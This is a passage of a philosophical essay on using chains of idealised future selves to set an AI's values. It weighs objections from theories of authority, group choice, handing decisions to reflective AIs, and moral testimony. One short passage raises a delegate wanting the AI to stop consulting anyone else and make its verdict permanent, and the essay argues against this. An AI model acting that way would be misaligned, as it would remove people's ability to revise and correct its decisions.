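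Carlsmith's last objection is that deferring to an ideal self is passive. Suppose a woman believes she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, her rule is just to do whatever she would do, which doesn't help her decide. At some point she has to choose without copying anyone. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend can refuse to follow such a self. On this view, improved selves are possible advisers, and Ines's verdict has no authority over Ruth until Ruth decides to give it some.

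### Does choosing each step break the circle?

The delegation chain seems to answer the circularity charge. Nobody has to define an improved Ruth in advance, because each person chooses the next by their own present attitudes. This definition starts from a fixed point and moves in one direction, so it isn't circular in the way the voting example is.

The chain's requirement is also harder to satisfy than self-approval, because somebody has to approve of each step before taking it. The lover of paperclips approves of the brainwashing only afterwards. Christiano made this point in reply to Carlsmith. He agreed that an idealised self doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thought it a useful guide, and hoped that people could take very small steps, approving of each one beforehand. However, he expected the guide to lose its value quickly, because once a few steps have fixed the most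 urgent and obvious faults in their situation, people face hard questions about which further improvements are best.

On the grounding reading, the problem arises at the first step. Ruth is supposed to pick the person whose decisions she most trusts, but it isn't clear what she would be trusting them to get right. If the chain's verdict is what makes things good, then choosing the rested Ruth would lead to one correct verdict and choosing the sleepless Ruth to another. Neither choice could be a mistake, so Ruth has no more reason to prefer the rested one than to charge Enoch's watch. She could avoid this circularity by choosing according to what she already wants, such as breakfast and a good night's sleep, but it's hard to see why those wishes should decide what happens to a planet.

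Ruth didn't choose the rule, either. Somebody else decided that each delegate should pick a favourite, that the steps should be short, and that the last delegate's opinion should count rather than, for example, the average opinion of the last thousand. The AI could let Ruth choose the rule, but it would first need a rule for interpreting her choice. Choosing each step therefore removes the circle from the definition, but the design of the process still needs to be justified. This is an ordinary problem about whether a method is reliable on the evidence reading, but on the grounding reading it is still the problem that Carlsmith raised.

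### Authority that serves the person who obeys

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a directive normally binds someone if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. This account of authority doesn't depend on improved selves. A pilot in thick cloud has reason to avoid other aircraft, and an air traffic controller can see them on radar, so the pilot should descend when the controller tells him to. He shouldn't weigh the instruction against his own guess, because the controller has already considered everything the pilot could be guessing about. But the controller has no authority over whom the pilot marries, partly because some decisions are worth making for oneself even at the risk of making them badly.

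Applied to the chain, Ines's verdict would bind Ruth if Ruth already has reasons that concern the creatures, such as a reason not to cause great suffering, and would respond to them better by following Ines. This kind of authority varies from subject to subject. Suppose Ines is right about unfamiliar minds 90% of the time, and the AI predicts her answer to a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she is right. Following the AI's prediction then gives the right answer this often:

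0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

If Ruth could only guess about the creatures, she should follow the prediction. But she might be right 95% of the time by herself about whether to prevent a famine, and in that case she should not follow it. The simple version of the chain ignores this difference and leaves everything to Ines.

Ines never issues an order, and Ruth has only a prediction of what a possible person would say, so the calculation includes the AI's errors. Murphy mentions that some critics raise a similar doubt about John Rawls, who based principles of justice on what people would agree to in an imaginary situation. They question whether the decisions of imaginary people can bind real ones. On Raz's account, the lack of a real agreement matters less, because whether a directive is binding depends on whether it helps the person who follows it, not on agreement.

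This kind of authority also does not always pass along the chain. H2 may have made promises or taken up projects that give her reasons Ruth never had. Ines could then be a very good guide to H2's reasons and still be a poor guide to Ruth's.

Raz's account fits best with the evidence reading, since it assumes that Ruth's reasons exist before anyone gives a verdict. It also works if those reasons come from what Ruth cares about now, but not if the verdict creates them. Of the answers considered here, it gives the chain the most defensible authority, but Ruth can limit and withdraw that authority.

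### Other people's futures

The planet doesn't belong to Ruth. Her neighbour Omar might have his own AI and his own chain of delegates, ending with a man who wants the planet to stay empty. On the grounding reading, Ines's approval makes the inhabited planet good for Ruth but gives Omar no reason to accept it. On the evidence reading, her approval may be evidence for Omar too. Even then, Ruth's AI would need more than a reliable judge before it settled the matter for everyone, just as a doctor who knows that an operation would help a patient still needs the patient's consent.

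Ruth and Omar could share one chain, if the procedure works for groups as Christiano and colleagues expect, but they would need a way to choose each delegate together. Suppose Ruth, Omar and their friend Lena rank three candidates:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Biologist | Judge | Monk |
| Omar | Judge | Monk | Biologist |
| Lena | Monk | Biologist | Judge |

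Two of the three members prefer the biologist to the judge, two prefer the judge to the monk, and two prefer the monk to the biologist. This cycle is Condorcet's paradox, which can affect any group that votes on more than two options. Whoever decides which vote comes first can decide who wins. Averaging scores avoids the cycle, but the members' scores have to be on a common scale.

Early steps can also shift power within a group, as Christiano noted in his reply to Carlsmith. Suppose a neighbourhood of 101 people decides by simple majority who will make the next decision. A majority of 51 could name themselves, then 26 of those could do the same, then 14, 8, 5, 3 and 2. After seven votes, each won by a majority of those still voting, two people would be in charge.

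If people run separate chains instead, their AIs may fight or make a deal. Suppose there are two planets. Ines values life on the far one at 8 and on the near one at 2, while Omar's final delegate values an empty near planet at 8 and an empty far one at 2. If they fight and each has an even chance of winning both planets, each expects 5, minus whatever they lose by fighting. If they agree that Ines gets the far planet and Omar's delegate gets the near one, each gets 8.

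Deals like this could settle many disputes between chains. They work less well if Omar's delegate objects to such creatures existing anywhere. They also favour whoever has the richest AI. People without an AI would have nothing to bargain with, and the creatures themselves would have no say.

The danger is greatest if someone makes one verdict permanent, which the procedure doesn't require. The AI uses the final delegate's opinion to choose today's action, and it can start again tomorrow from Ruth as she is then. But a launch may be impossible to undo, and a final delegate who is certain of her values might want the AI to stop consulting anyone else. Suppose a verdict has an 80% chance of being right, and later generations would correct half of all mistakes. Keeping the verdict open to revision raises the chance of ending with the right answer to 90%. It also lets people who had no place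 in Ruth's chain, including Omar's grandchildren, influence the answer.

### Must the delegates be human?

Ruth can appoint a machine at any link. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that society should eventually do something similar. The pseudonymous author wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He wants society to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their values in response.

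His main reasons are that AIs could become more virtuous than people, much cleverer, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He would hand over only after strong evidence that the AIs weren't hiding other aims. They should also be skilled at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, have done well at smaller tasks such as running a company, and not want to make their present values permanent.

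Much of his case depends on how easily a future could miss most of its potential value. On one theory of population ethics, a population is better the more total welfare it contains, so huge numbers of barely happy lives could make the best world. On another, an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above a certain level, so the same world could be worse than one with no people. He guesses that a world built on a compromise between reasonable theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world guided by no moral theory would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. The unguided world would then have less than 1% of the value of the best one. These guesses explain why he considers leaving humans in charge so risky.

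On the evidence reading, the delegates don't have to be versions of Ruth, because only the reliability of their judgment matters. If a reflective AI judges better than Ines, Ruth should prefer the AI. The grounding reading requires some connection to Ruth. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind such theories: the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends. An AI that reasoned its way to values Ruth could never share would fail that test, though a human delegate far down the chain might fail it too.

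Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, if there are no moral facts, the AIs should act like a parliament in which each moral theory's share of the seats matches the share of humans who would accept it after ideal reflection. The outcome would then depend on which kind of reflection counts as ideal, which is the problem Carlsmith raises. The AIs would also have to predict what a chain of human delegates would conclude, so they would not replace such a chain.

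People would also have to recognise a machine that deserved their trust. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but he also points out that philosophers who spend their lives on these questions disagree about the answers. They could probably recognise skilful argument, but a skilful arguer can still be wrong. He expects people who heard the correct answers from an AI would often ignore them, which he counts against leaving humans in control. But if the answers were as shocking as the one Ruth received, ignoring them might be reasonable.

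He compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters already give power to others. But voters can remove their representatives, while people who had given AIs control of the legal system might find it hard to take back. One route he favours is to give political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. Anyone able to create many such minds could then create voters who shared their own opinions.

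One complaint is that all this would deprive humans of a say. He replies that the present course may leave far more digital minds without a say, and that humans could keep control of nearby resources while AIs decided what to do with distant ones. This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks that only humans should have a say, but it doesn't show how people could tell in time that they had picked the wrong machines.

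Someone who accepts his argument can already act on it within the delegation chain by naming a reflective AI as H1, and nobody else has to follow. But a society that hands over its legal system makes the choice for everyone in it, including Omar, who might have preferred to keep choosing tomorrow's Omar as his delegate for a while longer.

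## Does deferring to a wiser self pass on its judgement?

Christiano and colleagues write that people can define utilities over "things I don't yet understand" by deferring to their future selves. The final delegate may well understand those things, but it's less clear what understanding the first person has afterwards.

Suppose the creatures on the planet that Ruth's AI could mine for metal are grey threads that lie in warm mud and hardly move. The AI predicts that Ines, Ruth's final delegate, would say the threads matter and nobody should kill them for metal. Ruth has looked at the pictures and can't see why they matter any more than moss does.

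The procedure gives Ruth's AI a ranking that puts leaving the planet alone above mining it. Ruth could go further and believe that the threads matter, on the grounds that Ines would say so. But she would have a judgement of her own only if she understood why killing them is wrong. Philosophers who write about moral testimony (taking someone's word on a moral question) disagree about how much it matters to understand this for oneself.

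### How much is Ruth taking on trust?

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. People happily follow the map. But Howell thinks there is something wrong with a person who simply believes the moral app's answers, even if they know it is reliable.

If Ines's explanation made Ruth see the point for herself, Howell would say that Ines had helped her but she was no longer deferring. He thinks people can also defer to themselves. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to think his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it. But if he had lost his values instead, and learned that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would be odd for him to adopt the view just because he once held it. So Ruth's difficulty would remain even if the final delegate were Ruth herself.

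How odd her deference is depends on why Ines thinks the threads matter:

| Ines's reason | What Ruth accepts on trust | Howell's term |
|---|---|---|
| The threads feel pain. | A fact, since Ruth already thinks pain matters | Empirical |
| Ruth's own values, properly weighed, count against mining. | A calculation from values she already has | Derivative |
| The threads have a kind of worth that Ruth has never recognised. | A new value | Foundational |

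Howell finds empirical deference unproblematic, derivative deference somewhat troubling, and foundational deference the most troubling. The philosopher Sarah McGrath makes a similar distinction in *Are there moral experts?*, a podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert. A student who writes down a history professor's remark that a certain Nazi was the worst of them is really relying on the professor's knowledge of history. In "pure" moral deference, one person adopts another's moral opinion even though both have the same information.

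Ruth should be able to get an answer to any plain factual question about the threads through narrow elicitation. If she still can't see why the threads matter, Ines must be relying on facts Ruth can't grasp or a value Ruth doesn't share. The chain exists to deal with such cases, so it can't avoid the more troubling kinds of deference.

### Knowledge without understanding

Some philosophers doubt that there is any moral knowledge to pass on, or that testimony can transmit it. Hills discusses both possibilities in *Moral Testimony* (2013). In her best-known argument, from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she grants that people can learn moral truths from others but denies that they gain moral understanding this way.

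Howell quotes her account of what understanding involves. Let p be a moral claim and q the reason why it is true. In the right circumstances, someone who understands why p is true can:

- follow another person's explanation of p, and explain it in their own words;
- conclude p from q, and give q as the reason when they know p;
- do the same with p′ and q′, a similar claim and its reason.

For example, let p be "kicking the dog is wrong" and q be "it hurts the dog". A child who understands that p is true because of q can work out, without being told, that pulling the cat's tail is wrong too, and can say why. Ruth has been told a p about the threads but no q, so she can do almost none of this.

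Hills concludes that adults have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts", though she allows exceptions. She contrasts a virtuous person, who is her own moral compass, with someone who merely has access to one, according to a talk abstract, *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*. Ruth has access to an excellent compass if Ines is as wise as the chain's designers hope.

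Hills gives Ruth a reason to want more than Ines's verdict, but it doesn't follow that Ruth should ignore the verdict. A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony gives only knowledge but denies that people would understand more by ignoring it. If Ruth ignores Ines, she still won't understand the threads, and she may also kill them.

Testimony can also include reasons. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) points out that one person can tell another that an act is wrong because it is cruel, and the listener then knows why it is wrong. That works if the listener knows what cruelty is. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to understanding. If she is right, even a clear explanation from Ines might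 not be enough, and Ruth might need to study the threads for years.

### Belief without feeling

Howell thinks a lack of understanding can't be the only problem with deferring. He describes Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his basic judgements from the app and can then justify everything that follows from them. Ursula can't explain her actions very well, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. She has something admirable that Urkel lacks, although he understands more.

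Howell argues that a good person's beliefs, feelings and motives support one another, and that someone who takes a belief on trust tends not to gain the feelings and motives that would normally go with it. Someone who hears from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may believe it but have no wish to listen to it. Ruth could likewise believe that the threads matter but feel nothing when she hears that a million of them have died.

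Ruth also may not be able to tell whether her new belief contradicts her old ones. Suppose she has always thought that only creatures with feelings matter. She can keep that principle if the threads matter because they feel pain, but she has to give it up if they matter for some other reason, and it may have guided many of her other decisions. She doesn't know which is true because she doesn't know Ines's reason.

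McGrath is less sure that feelings are the problem. In the interview, she recalls being excited by the idea that moral knowledge involves caring, which nobody can pick up from another person's word. She gave it up as a full explanation because belief seems to come before caring. Someone who realises they owe a friend more respect, for example, then begins to act differently. But that person already knows and likes the friend. Ruth has never cared about anything like the threads, so it's harder to see what her belief would lead to.

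McGrath (2023), in a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, thinks deference can yield knowledge but finds two other shortcomings in it. We expect people to give reasons for their moral views, and we admire those who do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Howell has a partial answer to the second point. Two children learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, and Sally because lying is wrong. Ruth can be like Sally and spare the threads because killing them is wrong. But McGrath's ideal requires her to spare them for the reasons that make killing them wrong, and she still can't do that.

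Opponents of moral deference have not agreed on what is wrong with it. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) accepts a moderate version of their complaint but argues that the major explanations, based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy, all fail.

Howell places the fault in the person, who may still be right to defer. This limits the damage to the delegation chain, which is meant to produce a good decision about a planet, not to make Ruth admirable. The problem would be more serious if the delegates also formed their opinions by deferring. If Ines took her view of the threads from a machine, which took it from the writings of somebody long dead, she would understand the threads no better than Ruth does. Before handing over to Ines, H2 should therefore check whether Ines can give her own reasons and apply them to new cases.

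### The case for deferring

Sliwa argues that moral testimony looks strange only because philosophers choose strange examples. In one of her everyday examples, Tom and Sara wonder whether they can fairly ask his parents, who are richer than hers, to pay more towards their wedding. They ask a friend, and nobody finds this troubling. The friend has no money at stake and may be better at recognising unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

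In the strange examples, she blames something other than the testimony. Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his suit. Something was badly wrong with Sam before he picked up the phone, and given his condition the call was a good idea. Ruth's ignorance is much more excusable than his, since nobody alive understands the threads. She may also be biased, because her own AI would get the metal.

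Sliwa's treatment of controversial questions is less helpful to Ruth. Eleanor asks a friend whether eating meat is wrong, and believes the answer. Thoughtful people disagree about this, so another equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a supposed Monet whose authenticity experts dispute. Neither can settle the question by picking one person to believe.

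Ruth is in the same position if her possible chains end with delegates who disagree about the threads. If nearly all the final delegates would spare the threads, Sliwa's defence applies much better to Ruth's reliance on Ines, as long as they don't agree only because they share a bias.

Enoch (2014) defends deference more boldly in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when everything else is equal. If an expert is more likely to be right, this duty can make deference admirable and even obligatory.

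Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that the threads matter, and Ines is right nine times in ten whichever answer is correct. If the AI accurately predicts that Ines would say the threads matter, Ruth should now think it about 79% likely that they do. Mining the planet would then carry a 79% chance of a grave wrong, and wanting to make up her own mind would hardly excuse Ruth for taking that risk. But if the metal would save human lives, leaving it in the ground could also wrong somebody.

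Enoch agrees that deference seems fishy and explains this by what moral emotions are about. A kind man who pulls a dog from a river is worried about the dog, rather than about doing whatever happens to be right. Ruth, acting on Ines's word, wants to do right, and she cares about the threads only because doing right happens to involve them. She learns from Ines that killing the threads is wrong, but not what makes it wrong. Enoch calls this kind of evidence "opaque", a term McGrath borrows. Ruth's way of relating to another living thing may be sad, but the threads are just as safe.

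### When the answer uses concepts the first person lacks

So far, Ruth has understood Ines's conclusion because both of them use the word "matter". Ines's reasons could be harder to report. Suppose people in Ines's time have discovered a property called "ommering", which is neither feeling nor thought, and the threads ommer.

Ruth can repeat this sentence without understanding it, as a patient can repeat the name of a disease she has never heard of. The patient can ask another doctor or look the word up, and soon learn what it means for her, such as which foods to avoid. Ruth has no such way to find out, because no one alive knows what ommering is and Ines may never exist.

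Christiano and colleagues consider a similar gap. They imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while the people overseeing it believe in miasma, a kind of bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say there was miasma, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a murderer obtained the guest list and poisoned all ten, it should say there was none. They add that these people's idea of miasma is too vague for unambiguous answers. Deciding what the AI ought to tell them is then a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

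If Ines, like Ruth, uses "matter" for whatever people must not destroy without a serious reason, her "yes" answers Ruth's question, even though Ruth can't understand the explanation. But people may have abandoned the concept by Ines's time, as they abandoned miasma, and replaced it with five others, of which two apply to the threads. An AI that translates this as "yes" makes a moral choice that Ruth can't examine, and "no" would be no more faithful.

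The procedure needs no translation because the AI only has to predict which of today's actions Ines would like best. Ruth understands what it means to mine a planet or leave it alone, so she can understand the answer. But she began by asking what she ought to do, and learning what Ines would prefer doesn't tell her whether Ines's verdict has the authority to settle that.

### Acting for a value one does not yet grasp

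Ruth might try to understand the threads herself. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work to acquire values they can't yet fully appreciate. For example, a student takes a class because she wants to come to love classical music. She can't give the beauty of the symphonies as her whole reason, since she barely hears it yet, and a wish for good marks wouldn't explain what she is trying to do. Callard says she acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a better grasp of the value than she has now. The student knows her present reason is inadequate, and she keeps listening partly to improve it.

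If Callard is right, a person can rationally act for a value before understanding it, as Ruth must if she follows the chain. But the student does the listening herself. H2 made a similar effort when she spent a year studying animal minds, and Ruth would too if Ines's verdict led her to study how the threads live. If Ruth only lets the AI spare them, she defers without aspiring. Even if every later delegate were an aspirant, Ruth would have learned only the ranking from them.

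Aspirants also need somewhere to start. The music student may have enjoyed a tune or admired a friend who plays the cello. Ruth might begin from a fondness for coral reefs or very old trees. If nothing in her life resembles what Ines sees in the threads, she has little to start from.

Proleptic reasons are better suited to decisions that can be reversed. If the student still dislikes symphonies after a year of concerts, she can give them up. Ruth can reverse a decision to leave the planet alone almost as easily, but she can't reverse a decision to mine it. So her half-formed appreciation of the threads is a better reason for sparing them than a similar appreciation of something else would be for killing them.

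Deference might even help Ruth learn. Sliwa notes that a trainee who asks her supervisor about difficult X-rays gets better at reading them. McGrath thinks people can calibrate their moral judgement by comparing it with other people's. Ruth could guess what Ines would think of each new creature, then check her guess against the AI's prediction. After a few hundred guesses, she might be right nearly every time.

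Even then, Ruth might not understand. Howell describes someone who gets good at spotting the marks of great music without responding to any of it, and thinks this person falls short of being a good critic. Ruth might similarly have learned to predict Ines without seeing what Ines sees. She would be more useful to her AI than before, but she would still be deferring to Ines.

### When a verdict is enough

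A defender of the chain can reply that the AI only has to choose between mining the planet and leaving it alone, and that it needs only the verdict to do so. Howell gives a similar example, in which a man with poor taste wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming any belief about which shirt looks best. Howell calls this active deference, and suspects that it is harmless with shirts but not in moral matters.

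The defender seems right about a single choice when the prediction is correct. Knowing how the surgeon operated doesn't help a patient recover faster. The reply is weaker when Ruth needs to use the verdict for something beyond that choice.

Ruth may need to check her AI's report. Sliwa imagines a normally reliable doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. The patient refuses because she knows what cyanide does. Ruth knows nothing comparable about the threads, so if her AI mistakenly reported that Ines wanted them dead, the report would sound no stranger to her than the true one.

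McGrath thinks that because nobody can look up the answers to moral questions, people mostly have to assess a supposed expert by their own moral judgement, and they tend to credit those who already agree with them. Sliwa replies that people also have to rely on their own senses to check someone else's eyesight, and that the lack of an independent test is just as much a reason not to trust oneself. Her reply may justify Ruth in trusting Ines, but it doesn't help Ruth notice when one of Ines's verdicts is wrong.

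Ruth may also have to explain the verdict to others. Suppose her neighbour Omar needs the metal and asks why he should go without it. McGrath describes a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but has given it up because his wife told him it was immoral. That is the only reason he can give for being a vegetarian, and it sounds odd, though nobody would find it odd if he turned left because she told him to. If Ines's reason were that the threads feel pain, Omar could dispute the evidence or offer to mine in a way that didn't hurt them. As it is, Ruth can only tell him how the chain arrived at Ines, and he can respond by citing a delegate of his own.

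Finally, new cases will come up. If explorers find red threads living in ice, Ruth can't work out from a verdict on the grey ones whether the red ones matter too, but her AI can run the chain again and predict what Ines would think of them. As long as the AI is available and reliable, Ruth's lack of understanding leads only to a short delay and the risk of another wrong prediction.

But somebody has to realise there is a question to ask. Suppose engineers warm the mud by two degrees to protect their pumps. The warming kills nothing, but Ines would consider it a catastrophe. If the AI runs the pumps or reviews the plan, it can compare the warm planet with the cool one and predict her objection. If the engineers do the work on their own, Ruth won't think to stop them, because she knows only that killing the threads is wrong.
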